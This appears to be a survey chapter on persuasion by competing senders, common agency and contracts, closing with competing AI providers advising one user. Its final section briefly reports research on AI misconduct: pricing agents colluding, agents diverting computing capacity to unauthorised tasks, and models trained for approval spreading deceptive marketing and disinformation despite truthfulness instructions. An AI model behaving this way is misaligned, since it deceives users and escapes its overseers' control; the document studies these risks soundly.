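A designer who controls all the sources can also persuade less often when they report separately. Jia, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Persuasion by Parts*, give an example with two components that each score 1 or −2 with equal probability, and a buyer who accepts the system if its expected total score is at least 0. A single tester who sees both components can give the same favourable report unless both score −2. The expected total after such a report is exactly 0, so the buyer accepts three-quarters of the time. If two testers each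 see one component and report separately, the designer can get the buyer to accept at most three-fifths of the time. Jia and colleagues prove that, for any number of independent components, separate testers can achieve an acceptance probability of at least 1/144 of the square of a single tester's.

### A receiver who consults one sender

So far the senders' preferences have been public. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, study senders who are unsure of one another's preferences and a receiver who compares their rules and then hears from only one of them. They prove that the receiver learns everything it needs in every equilibrium if each sender thinks another might share the receiver's preferences.

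In an example from the paper's earlier version, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and a policymaker wants to implement it only if it is beneficial. Two experts know which it is. Independently and with a small probability, say 0.1, each expert is unbiased and wants what the policymaker wants. Otherwise the expert is biased and wants the policy implemented regardless. Everyone gets a payoff of 1 if their preferred action is taken and 0 otherwise.

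| Whom the policymaker hears | Policymaker's payoff | Each expert's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **The only expert available** | 0.55 | 1 |
| **Both experts, in one equilibrium** | 0.595 | 0.955 |
| **One of the two, after comparing their rules** | 1 | 0.55 |

The policymaker gains by consulting only one of the two experts, because they then compete to be chosen by offering more informative rules for making recommendations. Suppose both plan to recommend implementation whatever they find. Expert 2 can promise that, if it turns out to be unbiased, it will oppose a harmful policy. It loses nothing by this promise, since an unbiased expert would want to stop such a policy anyway. The policymaker then picks expert 2, who will stop 10 per cent of harmful policies.

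Expert 1 can match this by promising to oppose a random 10 per cent of harmful policies, and also to oppose them whenever it is unbiased. This stops 19 per cent of harmful policies, so the policymaker prefers expert 1. Expert 1 loses nothing by matching, because expert 2's advice would have stopped as many policies anyway. Either expert can keep improving on the other's offer in this way until both promise complete honesty.

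If both experts are certain to be biased, neither gains from honesty, so both can recommend implementation every time, and the policymaker gets 0.5. If each expert has even a one-in-a-million chance of being unbiased, the policymaker gets 1 by the theorem. But the first improvement would then raise the policymaker's payoff by only 0.0000005, so the result relies on a receiver who notices tiny differences between rules, just as security games rely on an attacker who notices tiny differences in coverage.

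This is a game among leaders with private types. Each expert commits to a rule for what it will say if biased and if unbiased, knowing only the probabilities of the other's possible types. Gradwohl and colleagues call the solution a Nash equilibrium because the experts choose their rules before learning their own types. Unlike in an ordinary Bayes-Nash equilibrium, an expert that learned it was biased would want to withdraw its promise of honesty, and only the commitment prevents this.

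Competing senders may be better off if they cannot commit, whereas a single sender, like any single leader, is never worse off for being able to commit. If the experts could change their advice after learning their types, the policymaker could reasonably ignore both. It would then be indifferent between its two actions, and if it chose to implement the policy, each expert's expected payoff would be 0.95 instead of 0.55.

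## Several principals contracting with one agent

Firms, regulators and lobbyists more often compete through what they pay, charge or permit than through what they reveal. Economists call a leader who offers such terms a *principal* and the follower an *agent*. In *common agency*, several principals simultaneously offer terms to the same agent.

Bernheim and Whinston (1986) developed the first general model in *Common Agency*. They distinguish *delegated* from *intrinsic* common agency. In the delegated case, several principals choose the same agent, as when manufacturers sell through one broker. In the intrinsic case, the agent's decisions affect all the principals whether or not they chose the agent, as when state and federal governments both tax a firm. In later models, the agent can accept some offers and refuse others under delegated common agency, but must accept all or none under intrinsic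 common agency.

The agent in the 1986 model has a hidden action but no hidden type. The principals see results, such as sales, but not the agent's effort, and each promises a payment for every possible result. Only the total payment matters to the agent, so any principal can offset what the others have offered. If it wants the agent to receive 10 for a good result and a rival has promised 4, it adds 6. In equilibrium, the total payment must be the cheapest one that induces the agent's action, since otherwise any principal could switch to a cheaper total and keep the saving. The action may still be inefficient. Bernheim and Whinston prove that separate principals bring about the efficient action only if cooperating principals could do so as cheaply as if they could see the agent's effort.

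### Why asking for the type is not enough

A single leader loses nothing by asking the follower only for its type. When there are several principals, each can lose by doing so, because the agent also knows what the others have offered. Han and Xiong (2023) call this knowledge *market information* in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment*.

Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, give an example in which the agent has only one possible type, so asking for it reveals nothing. Each principal controls a decision that can be A, B or C. The cells give the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent:

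| | Principal 2: A | Principal 2: B | Principal 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: A** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| **Principal 1: B** | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Principal 1: C** | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each principal lets the agent choose between B and C. The agent takes B from both, and everyone gets 1. Principal 2 would get 2 if it offered A instead and the agent still took B from principal 1. But the agent would then take C from principal 1 for a payoff of 10, and principal 2 would lose 1. Principal 1's offer of C therefore deters principal 2 from offering A, even though the agent never takes C.

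The agent has only one type, so a principal who asks only for the type must assign a single decision and can't also offer C as a deterrent. If principal 1 offered only B, principal 2 would offer A. When neither principal can offer a choice or randomise, the only equilibrium is for both to offer C, and everyone gets 0.

A principal could also ask the agent to report the rivals' offers. But those offers may depend on what the agent reports about the first principal's offer, which depends on what the agent reports about the rivals' offers, and so on. Preston McAfee pointed out this infinite regress in 1993. Larry Epstein and Michael Peters showed in 1999 that a universal language for describing offers would solve it, but the language is too complicated for most applications.

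### The menu theorem

Peters (2001) and Martimort and Stole (2002) found a simpler solution. According to their *menu theorem*, any equilibrium outcome that principals can reach with questionnaires, negotiations or other communication schemes is also an equilibrium outcome when each principal just offers a menu and the agent picks one item from each.

An agent who understands a questionnaire in effect chooses among the results its possible answers would produce, so the principal can offer those results directly as a menu. The agent's choice then reflects everything it knows, including the rivals' offers. In the example above, an agent who takes C from principal 1 does so because principal 2 has offered A. A menu may therefore need more items than the agent has types.

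The theorem assumes that principals keep their commitments and leave the final choice to the agent. Han and Xiong show that the theorem can fail otherwise. In their example, two principals each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 1, each gets 1. If only principal 2 chooses 1, principal 2 gets −8 and principal 1 gets 8. If principal 2 chooses 0, both get 0. The agent's payoff always equals principal 1's.

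With menus, the principals can't both end up choosing 1. Principal 2's menu would have to include 1, so principal 1 could offer only 0, and the agent would take 1 from principal 2. But if principal 2 reserves the final choice for itself until it has seen principal 1's offer, it can choose 1 if principal 1 has offered only 1, and 0 otherwise. Principal 1 then gains nothing by deviating, and both get 1.

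Even where the theorem holds, it does not identify the equilibrium menus. A principal with 20 possible outcomes has more than a million possible menus, and the best one depends on what the other principals offer.

### One screening problem per principal

*Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) breaks the search for equilibrium menus into separate problems. The method works best when each principal cares only about the agent's type and its own outcome, not about what the agent takes from the other principals.

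The first step is to work out how much the agent values one principal's outcome, given the rivals' menus. Write *V*(*o*, *r*, *t*) for the payoff of type *t* when it takes outcome *o* from this principal and *r* from the rivals, whose menus allow the combinations in *R*. The agent's *indirect utility* is

*v*(*o*, *t*) = max over *r* in *R* of *V*(*o*, *r*, *t*).

For example, a mobile network can assume that each customer will combine its plan with whichever phone on the market suits them best. The competition then affects the network's problem only through *v*.

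The second step is to solve an ordinary *screening problem*, in which a single principal designs options for an agent of unknown type. The principal assigns an outcome φ(*t*) to each type. Write μ(*t*) for the probability of type *t* and *u* for the principal's payoff. The problem is:

maximise Σ_t μ(*t*) · *u*(φ(*t*), *t*)

subject to *v*(φ(*t*), *t*) ≥ *v*(φ(*s*), *t*) for all types *t* and *s*.

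The constraint ensures that no type prefers an outcome meant for another. The principal's menu consists of the outcomes that φ assigns. With 20 outcomes and two types, there are 400 assignments to consider instead of about a million menus.

Feng proves that no other menu does better against the same rivals. Whatever menu a principal offers, each type ends up with some outcome from it, and these outcomes form an assignment that satisfies the constraints of the screening problem, which already optimizes over all such assignments.

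The third step is to check that the principals' solutions are compatible. Each solution assumes that an indifferent agent chooses what that principal prefers, and one agent may not be able to satisfy all the principals. Feng's test requires that, for every type, at least one of the agent's favourite combinations gives every principal the payoff it planned on. If the solutions pass, the menus form an equilibrium.

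### Optimal menus that do not fit together

Feng gives an example that fails the test. With colours as labels, each of two principals can supply the agent with something red or something blue. One type of agent wants contrast, and the other wants everything blue:

| | Contrast type | Blue type |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's payoff** | 10 if the colours differ, less if they match | 10 if both are blue, at most 0 otherwise |
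| **Principal's payoff from supplying red** | 5 | 0 |
| **Principal's payoff from supplying blue** | 0 | 10 |

Suppose principal 2 offers both colours. The contrast type can then get 10 whichever colour it takes from principal 1, because it can take the other from principal 2. Since this type is indifferent, principal 1 can assign it red in the screening problem and assign blue to the blue type, which is the best possible result for principal 1. Principal 2 reasons the same way, so each principal plans to offer both colours.

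But the contrast type takes red from one principal and blue from the other, so only one principal gets 5. If 90 per cent of agents are the contrast type, each principal expects 5.5 on average under its own plan, but together they get only 6.5, so at least one gets 3.25 or less. That principal could get 4.5 by removing blue from its menu, because the contrast type would then always take red from it. These menus are therefore not an equilibrium, however the tie is broken. Feng shows that this is so whenever the contrast type makes up more than four-fifths of the population.

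Other menus can still form an equilibrium. If both principals offer only red, each gets 4.5. A principal who added blue would lose the contrast type's red order and get at most 1.

Menus that fail the test can still be an equilibrium. If 75 per cent of agents are the contrast type, and this type tosses a coin to decide where to take red, each principal gets 4.375 by offering both colours and only 3.75 by removing blue. Offering only red is also an equilibrium in this case, so the principals could end up in the one that is worse for both.

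The solutions always pass if the agent is never indifferent between two combinations, or if its ranking of one principal's outcomes doesn't depend on what it takes from the others. They also pass if every principal but one offers a single item, because the agent can then break ties in favour of the principal who offers a choice.

### Menu items that nobody picks

Feng calls unused menu items that deter a rival, like C in Martimort and Stole's example, *strategic shields*. The decomposition can't find equilibria that depend on them, because it builds each menu only from outcomes that it assigns to some type. If the agent is never indifferent, it finds every other equilibrium with non-random menus.

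The decomposition misses some equilibria that are better for the principals. In one of Feng's examples, it finds an equilibrium that gives them payoffs of 3.5 and 2, but misses one where principal 1's menu includes an unused item and the payoffs are 4 and 2.

The main method does not cover Martimort and Stole's own example, because each principal's payoff there depends on both decisions. Feng extends the method to such games by assuming that the agent never changes its choice when a principal removes items the agent would not have picked. This assumption is restrictive because an indifferent agent may choose differently from a shorter menu.

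### The fixed point remains

After the decomposition, finding menus that are optimal against one another is still a fixed-point problem. Each principal's screening problem depends on the rivals' menus, and those come from screening problems that depend on its own menu. In the colour example, it is optimal for a principal to offer both colours if the rival offers both and, when the contrast type is common, only red if the rival offers only red. Feng's method makes it possible to use standard tools for each principal's part of the problem and to check whether the menus in a proposed set are optimal against one another.

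In one of Feng's applications, the agent wants two principals' decisions to add up to its type. Suppose the type lies between 0 and 10. A federal regulator wants its decision to be 0 for types below 5 and 5 for the others, and a state regulator wants to supply the rest. The federal regulator can offer 0 or 5, and the state regulator can offer any number from 0 to 5. An agent of type 7 takes 5 from the federal regulator and 2 from the state regulator, which is what all three want. Feng gives conditions under which such a combination of coarse and fine menus is still an equilibrium when the state regulator's preferences differ somewhat from the agent's.

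In another application, two firms sell to a consumer who must buy from both or neither. Feng finds equilibria in which the firms divide the goods between them and charge equal prices. Suppose each sells half of a package that consumers value at between 100 and 200, all values being equally likely. Each firm charges about 66.7, a third of consumers refuse to pay the combined 133.3, and the firms together earn 88.9 per potential customer. A single seller would charge 100 for the package, sell it to everyone and earn 100. Both the firms and their customers would therefore be better off if the firms set their prices together.

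### Principals who cooperate

Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026), in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, study principals who act together. Each has a separate job for the same agent, who chooses an action for each job. The principals share their results and design one joint contract that maximises their total payoff. Designing the contract is a single optimisation problem, so there is no need to find an equilibrium among the principals.

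In one example, two principals each get 1 if their job succeeds. Careless work succeeds a third of the time and costs the agent nothing. Careful work succeeds half the time and costs 1/18. A principal acting alone must pay 1/3 for a success to make careful work worthwhile, and is left with 1/3 on average, so the two get 2/3 in total. If they instead pay 4/5 only when both jobs succeed, the agent does equally well being careful on both or careless on both, and worse being careful on just one. The principals expect to receive 1 and pay 1/5, which leaves them 4/5.

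Two successes are stronger evidence of careful work than one, so the principals can pay less for the same effort. With enough identical jobs, they can capture almost all the value the agent creates.

The number of joint results grows exponentially with the number of principals. Twenty jobs that can each succeed or fail have more than a million joint results. But if the jobs are identical and the principals want careful work on all of them, the payment can depend only on the number of successes, which has 21 possible values. There are also fewer distinct deviations to consider, since only the number of jobs the agent neglects matters. Bhaskar and colleagues use this symmetry to compute the best contract for *k* identical principals in time polynomial in *k*, provided the numbers of actions and results per job are fixed. The exponent grows with those numbers.

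If the jobs differ, finding the best contract is NP-hard, even with three actions and three results per job. The proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list multiply to a given target. Each principal is assigned one number, and the agent's three actions for that principal are to include the number, leave it out, or do nothing. The principals' total reward rises with the logarithm of the product, because logarithms add up across principals. The payment they need to make also rises with the product, because an idle agent becomes more likely to produce the same results as a working one. The reduction balances the two so that the principals' payoff is highest when the product equals the target, which is possible only if some of the numbers multiply to it.

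Conflicting aims and a large number of principals each make the problem hard. Two cooperating principals can treat their jobs as one larger job and find the best contract in polynomial time. When two leaders have conflicting aims, an equilibrium may not exist, and finding one is PPAD-hard in general. With many different principals, the problem is hard even if they all want the same thing.

This comparison is limited because the agent in Bhaskar and colleagues' model has hidden actions but no hidden type. Cooperating principals who faced an agent of unknown type would act like a single leader who controls all their outcomes. Myerson's linear program would find their best menu of lotteries, but it would need variables for every combination of outcomes. Two principals with ten outcomes each have 100 combinations, and ten such principals have ten billion.

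An equilibrium can be easy to compute even when the principals' interests conflict. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) studies principals who pay in proportion to measured results, and identifies cases in which maximising a single concave function gives an equilibrium. Suppose two principals each gain 1 per unit of effort, and effort *a* costs the agent *a*²/2. In equilibrium, each pays 1/3 per unit and the agent supplies 2/3 of a unit. This effort maximises the principals' total gain minus three times the agent's cost. Cooperating principals would maximise their total gain minus twice the cost, and the agent would supply one unit. In this example, the equilibrium is as easy to compute as the cooperative contract.

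### Contracts that make honesty optimal

Principals who won't cooperate may still accept rules set by an intermediary, such as a freelancing platform. *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Lavi and colleagues, 2021) designs rules under which no principal needs to predict the others' behaviour. In its model the hidden types belong to the principals, each of whom privately knows how much it values each result. The agent's action is hidden, but everyone knows what each action costs the agent.

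In an ordinary *first-price* contract, each principal names an amount for each result and pays it if that result occurs. The outcome can be very inefficient. Suppose an agent can carry out one of three projects, which cost it 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Project 1 is worth 1 to each of 48 principals, project 2 is worth 1.1 to one other principal, and project 3 is worth 1.2 to another. If the last two principals offer their full values and the other 48 offer nothing, the agent chooses project 3, which creates a net value of 1 instead of 48. This is an equilibrium because any one of the 48, acting alone, would have to offer at least 1, its full value for project 1, to attract the agent.

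Alon and colleagues adapt the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) auction, in which a bidder's payment depends on how its bid affects the others. Each principal reports its values, and the payments lead the agent to choose the action with the highest total reported value, net of its cost. A principal's expected payment is

*h*(others' reports) − (others' reported value from the chosen action − the agent's cost),

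where *h* can be any function that ignores the principal's own report. Subtracting this payment from the principal's own value leaves it with the total net value minus *h*. It can't influence *h*, and the agent maximises the total net value according to the reports, so the principal does best to report its true values whatever the others report. Nobody has to find a fixed point. Alon and colleagues prove that, when the agent maximises reported net value, only contracts of this form make honesty optimal in every case.

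These contracts may require the agent to pay the principals after some results, or may leave a principal worse off than if it had stayed out. Sometimes one of these problems is unavoidable even with a single principal. Suppose the agent can work at a cost of 1 and always succeed, or shirk for free and succeed half the time. Work is efficient if the principal values success at more than 2. If the agent never has to pay the principal, it must receive at least 2 for a success to choose work, because shirking would earn it at least half of that payment.

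With only one principal, *h* is a constant, and the formula gives an expected payment of *h* if the agent shirks and *h* + 1 if it works. A principal who values success at 0 must not lose by taking part, so *h* can't be positive. So the expected payment for work is at most 1, which is too little to make the agent work.

Alon and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that determines whether a setting allows a contract that avoids both problems, and another that computes the payments if it does. The example with the 48 principals allows such a contract. Alon and colleagues leave open how much net value a contract could guarantee in the remaining settings if it did not have to achieve the maximum.

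*BROCADE* (2026) studies a similar problem with several agents, whose effort is hidden, and several principals, whose values for the success of a shared project are private. A broker collects money from the principals and pays the agents separately. If the broker must not pay out more than it collects, no truthful contract without randomisation can guarantee any fixed fraction of what the agents would achieve with a budget equal to the highest principal's value, even with two agents. Randomised contracts can guarantee a fraction that shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of principals, but this is a fraction of what the agents would achieve with a different budget, equal to a quarter of the most the broker could raise by charging a single price that at least two principals would pay.

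## Competing AI providers and one user

A company that releases a chatbot commits to a strategy, because the trained model fixes how the chatbot will answer any question until the company replaces it. Users can try several companies' models before deciding how to use them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, treat the companies as leaders and a user with private information as the follower. They prove a guarantee on how well the user does if no company shares her interests. The guarantee holds in every equilibrium among the companies, and the proof does not require finding any of them.

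### The order of play

1. Every company, or *provider*, simultaneously commits to a *conversation rule*. The rule gives the probabilities of the provider's next message, given what it has observed and the conversation so far.
2. The user sees all the rules and decides how she will question the providers and act on their answers.
3. Chance draws the state of the world and what each side observes. The user sees her own private information, and all the providers see the same separate information.
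4. The user talks to each provider privately for a fixed number of rounds and then acts.

Everyone's payoff lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the user's action and the state. A provider therefore cares what the user does, but not whose model she uses. If each provider sends a single message and the user has no private information, the game is multi-sender persuasion.

### Biases that cancel out

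The main assumption, *market alignment*, concerns the providers as a group. Write *u* for the user's payoff and *U*ᵢ for provider *i*'s. There must be non-negative weights *w*ᵢ that sum to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every action *a* and state *y*.

Some weighted average of the providers' payoffs must match the user's to within ε, up to a constant, though each provider's own payoffs may be far from hers.

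Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models from several drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants to sell its own drug. One company's sale is another's loss, so the biases cancel out in the average. Suppose there are two drugs and each patient needs one of them:

| Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
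| **Drug 1, correctly** | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Drug 1, wrongly** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Drug 2, correctly** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Drug 2, wrongly** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

Each provider would rather sell its own drug to the wrong patient than have its rival's drug go to the right one. But the doctor's payoff is exactly the average of the providers' payoffs, so ε is 0.

Suppose 30 per cent of patients need drug 1, and provider 1 is the doctor's only adviser. Its best strategy, like the prosecutor's with the judge, is to recommend drug 1 for everyone who needs it and for 3/7 of those who don't. The doctor is then right 70 per cent of the time and gets a payoff of 0.58, the same as if she prescribed drug 2 to everyone. A provider who shared her interests would tell her the truth, and she would get 0.7.

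A single misaligned adviser can sometimes help a user. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a user who has to guess a string of zeros and ones with advice from an AI that wants her to guess as many ones as possible. They prove that the AI's best rule for advising her can raise her expected number of correct guesses by at most half, and not at all if the digits are independent.

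### The theorem

Let *V* be the payoff the user would get from a single provider who shared her interests, and let *C*\* be the rule that provider would use. The theorem guarantees the user at least *V* − 2ε in every equilibrium.

To prove it, take any equilibrium and let one provider switch to *C*\*. The user can ignore the other providers, so she now gets at least *V*. Write E for the average over outcomes in the equilibrium and D for the average after the switch. In an equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so

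D[*U*ᵢ] ≤ E[*U*ᵢ] for every provider *i*.

Multiplying each inequality by *w*ᵢ and adding them up gives D[Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ] ≤ E[Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ]. By market alignment, the weighted sum is always within ε of *u* − *c*. Therefore

*V* − *c* − ε ≤ D[Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ] ≤ E[Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ] ≤ E[*u*] − *c* + ε,

and so E[*u*] ≥ *V* − 2ε.

In the drug example, the doctor gets the full 0.7 in every equilibrium. If both providers used provider 1's favourite rule, provider 1 would get 0.64 and provider 2 would get 0.52. Provider 2 could then raise its payoff to 0.82 by telling the truth, so this is not an equilibrium. Whenever the doctor gets less than 0.7, the providers' payoffs add up to less than the 1.4 they would total if she knew the truth, so at least one provider would gain by revealing it.

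The proof requires the outcome D to be the same whichever provider switches, because otherwise the inequalities describe different situations and can't be usefully added. This condition holds if *C*\* lets the user learn her best action exactly, since she then takes that action no matter who told her. She can learn it exactly if, for example, a provider's messages can carry everything it has observed. If messages are too short for that, the user combines the new messages with those of the remaining providers, so the outcome can depend on who switched.

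Consulting several biased sources does not guarantee a decision-maker the payoff of full information. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge whose payoff is the sum of a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts if she learns nothing. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defence lawyer makes half of the guilty look innocent. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. A prosecutor who knew the defence lawyer's disclosure rule would reveal the truth, because that would raise the prosecutor's own payoff from 2/3 to 4/3.

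### A user who picks one provider

The condition on D is unnecessary if the user compares the rules and then talks only to the provider whose rule is best for her, as a hospital might after a trial period. The other providers still get payoffs from her action. Suppose she gets less than *V* − 2ε in some equilibrium. She would then choose any provider who switched to *C*\* and talk to nobody else, so the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched. The same sum gives a contradiction. This version makes no assumption about how much a conversation can convey.

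A similar result by Gradwohl and colleagues requires some chance that an expert is unbiased, but this one holds even if every provider is certain that all the others are biased.

Collina and colleagues also consider a user who talks to everyone, reports her honest estimates in every round and is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best. Small differences in what she learns then change her behaviour only slightly, so D only has to be roughly the same whoever switches. The resulting bound also assumes that the two sides' information overlaps in a particular way, and it is very loose for short conversations. With two possible actions, the formula guarantees an error below 0.1 in her estimates, with 99 per cent probability, only after 600 trillion rounds.

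### Do the providers have to find an equilibrium?

Hossain and colleagues showed that equilibria among competing senders are hard to compute, so real providers may never reach one. The proof only requires that no provider would gain by switching to *C*\*, which is a weaker condition than equilibrium. When messages can carry everything, *C*\* is full disclosure, which a provider can consider without solving a hard problem. If some providers could gain up to η by switching, then by the same sum the user loses at most 2ε + η.

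A similar result holds when providers keep revising their rules. Suppose *C*\* is full disclosure and, over many rounds, no provider's average payoff is more than η below what it would have earned by disclosing fully in every round. Then the user's average payoff is at least *V* − 2ε − η, even if the rules never converge. This still assumes that she knows the current rules in every round.

The theorem does not imply that providers will get that far. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes that the players reach an equilibrium of a highly complex game and that the user draws the right conclusions from everything she hears. They call for protocols that do not depend on such implausible behaviour.

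They simulated a simple version in which the user picks one provider, has no private information, and takes whatever action that provider recommends. The games had a handful of states, three to nine actions and up to six providers, who took turns switching to better rules. In one game, each of three states has a right action that gives the user 0.92, a safe action that gives her 0.78, and others that give her 0.10. Every provider gets 0.70 from the safe action. Providers 1, 2 and 3 get 0.95 from the right action in states 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and 0.10 from it elsewhere. If the states are equally likely, the providers can outbid one another like this:

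| Provider picked | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | right | safe | safe | 0.827 |
| **2** | right | right | safe | 0.873 |
| **3** | right | right | right | 0.92 |

Provider 2 raises its payoff from 0.50 to 0.583 by outbidding provider 1, and provider 3 raises its payoff from 0.30 to 0.383 by outbidding provider 2. A provider that has not been picked can change the outcome only by offering the user more, so the user's payoff rises at every step. The process therefore cannot cycle, and it must stop if there are finitely many rules. The same argument does not apply to a user who listens to every provider.

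In the simulations, the user never got less than the theorem guarantees, and sometimes she got exactly that. Adding a second provider often helped her considerably. In about a quarter of the groups of providers built from film ratings, the process ended in a better equilibrium for her than the worst one. The conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition does not always help her when market alignment fails.

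### Is the user inside the average?

Collina and colleagues tested market alignment with language models in place of providers. For *ETHICS*, a collection of moral scenarios, the user was GPT-4.1 mini, which they told to judge 1,000 scenarios by common sense. The 100 providers were the same model, each given a different rephrasing of that prompt. For *MovieLens*, a collection of film ratings, the user's payoff was the average human rating of each film, and the providers were again 100 variants of one prompt.

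The researchers looked for the non-negative weights that best reproduced the user's scores and tested them on scenarios and films that they had held out. The table shows how much lower the mean squared error was than that of the best single provider:

| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights that sum to 1** | 52% | 71% |
| **Any non-negative weights** | 52% | 75% |
| **Providers with non-zero weight (any non-negative weights)** | about 18 | about 26 |

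Because these errors are squared, cutting the squared error by 52 per cent reduces the typical error by about 30 per cent, and cutting it by 75 per cent halves the typical error. The results were similar when the prompts described six characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or fans of six film genres.

The researchers also compared real people's answers to Pew opinion surveys with those of nine language models. The best weighted combination of models matched individual respondents better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as they added models.

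One reason to expect market alignment is that developers may all aim at the user's interests but make random errors. If these errors are independent and average out to zero, the plain average of many providers will be close to the user's interests. The paper's bound for this case requires about 610 providers to reach ε = 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence when there are ten actions and 100 states. The film data count against this explanation. The plain average of 100 variants did worse than the best single variant, so the variants' errors must have been partly shared.

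The tests are also weaker than the theorem requires, because they measure average error, while ε is the largest error over all actions and states. If the best combination misjudged a single film by 0.3, the theorem would guarantee the user only *V* − 0.6. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that a small average error is necessary but not sufficient. The models in these tests also had no commercial interests, and the ETHICS providers differed from the user only in the wording of a prompt.

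### Shared biases and side payments

Competition cannot remove a bias that all the providers share. Suppose the judge can choose between two prosecutors who both want convictions. If both use the rule that is best for a single prosecutor, neither can raise the conviction rate, so this is an equilibrium. The judge then does no better than with one prosecutor. No weighted average of the prosecutors' payoffs tracks hers, so the theorem gives her no guarantee.

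Collusion is a limited threat to the user if the providers cannot pay one another. Suppose they agree on rules that leave each of them at least as well off as *C*\* would. The weighted sum of their payoffs is then at least as high as under *C*\*, so by the same reasoning as before the user loses at most 2ε. This bound can fail if side payments are possible. Say the user's payoff is 0.9 times provider 1's plus 0.1 times provider 2's, and misleading advice would lower provider 1's payoff by 0.1 and raise provider 2's by 0.5. The user would lose 0.04, but if provider 2 paid 0.3 to provider 1 for going along, both providers would be 0.2 better off.

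*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model pricing agents that found stable collusive strategies without explicit coordination. Providers might not also collude on advice, since a rival can monitor a price much more easily than a conversation rule.

The theorem protects only the user, who may want something that harms others. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks. Market prices restrain the agents, because useful work becomes more valuable as they do less of it. But diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, and no firm accounts for the risk it creates for the others.

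### Rules that the user cannot see

The user has to notice when a provider switches to *C*\*. Suppose the doctor cannot see the providers' rules and expects nothing useful from either of them. She prescribes drug 2 to everyone, and a provider who started telling the truth would not change her decisions. It is then an equilibrium for both providers to give useless advice, and she gets 0.58 instead of 0.7 even though ε is 0.

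Collina and colleagues defend the assumption of commitment by pointing out that training a model is expensive and its weights stay fixed after release, so users can learn how it behaves. They expect models without commitment to become more relevant as AI agents change over time. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that AI advisers already cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. It uses a standard model of advice without commitment, known as *cheap talk*. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1, which the user wants to match. If the adviser wants her to choose a number 0.12 higher than the true one, the most it can credibly tell her is whether the true number is above or below 0.26.

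Users can also learn from experience, but this takes longer when there are more providers. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies software that compares recommendations from competing platforms on a user's behalf. Platforms can exaggerate, and the user discovers an item's true value only after choosing it. If she keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum and her software can only choose at random. If she keeps records, Zheng and colleagues can guarantee that she does at least as well as on her original platform, but the number of interactions needed grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

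In one example, a user's original platform offers items worth 0.5, another offers items worth 1, and the rest offer items worth 0. With 20 platforms that all claim the maximum, she averages at most 0.15 over the first ten interactions. Adding providers makes it easier for a weighted average of their interests to match the user's, but it also gives her more claims to check.

Providers who compete for approval may become less honest if their audience cannot check what they say. In simulations in *Moloch's Bargain*, models trained to win over audiences increased sales by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. On simulated social media, they increased engagement by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The theorem does not apply to such audiences, because it concerns a user who judges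 each rule by the decisions it leads her to make.

### Several users with different interests

The theorem assumes one user, or many with identical interests. In their follow-up, Collina and colleagues let users differ, and each user picks one provider. They assume each provider's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each user, and each user's payoff is close to a weighted sum of the providers' terms for her. If providers can commit to a different rule for each user, then in every equilibrium each user does almost as well as she would with an aligned provider who knows only what every provider knows.

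The guarantee can fail if each provider must offer everyone the same rule, as the developer of a freely downloadable model does. Suppose two providers know a number between 1 and 20, and each of two users gets 1 for guessing it and 0.1 for passing. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 guesses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 passes. Provider 2 gets 1/3 if user 2 guesses correctly and 2/3 if user 1 passes. If neither provider reveals anything, both users pass and each provider gets 2/3. A provider who revealed the number would inform both users and get only 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium and each user gets 0.1.

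With separate rules, provider 1 can tell the number to user 1 alone, which raises provider 1's payoff from 2/3 to 1 while user 2 stays uninformed. Provider 2 has the same incentive to tell user 2. In equilibrium both users learn the number and get 1, and each provider gets 1/3.

A single rule for everyone also works if each provider's payoff is a weighted sum of the users' own payoffs and the provider can reveal everything it knows. In the Pew survey data, this stronger condition gave errors about 30 to 40 per cent larger. When providers use personalised rules that users cannot see, a user can no longer learn from others' experience how a provider will treat her.
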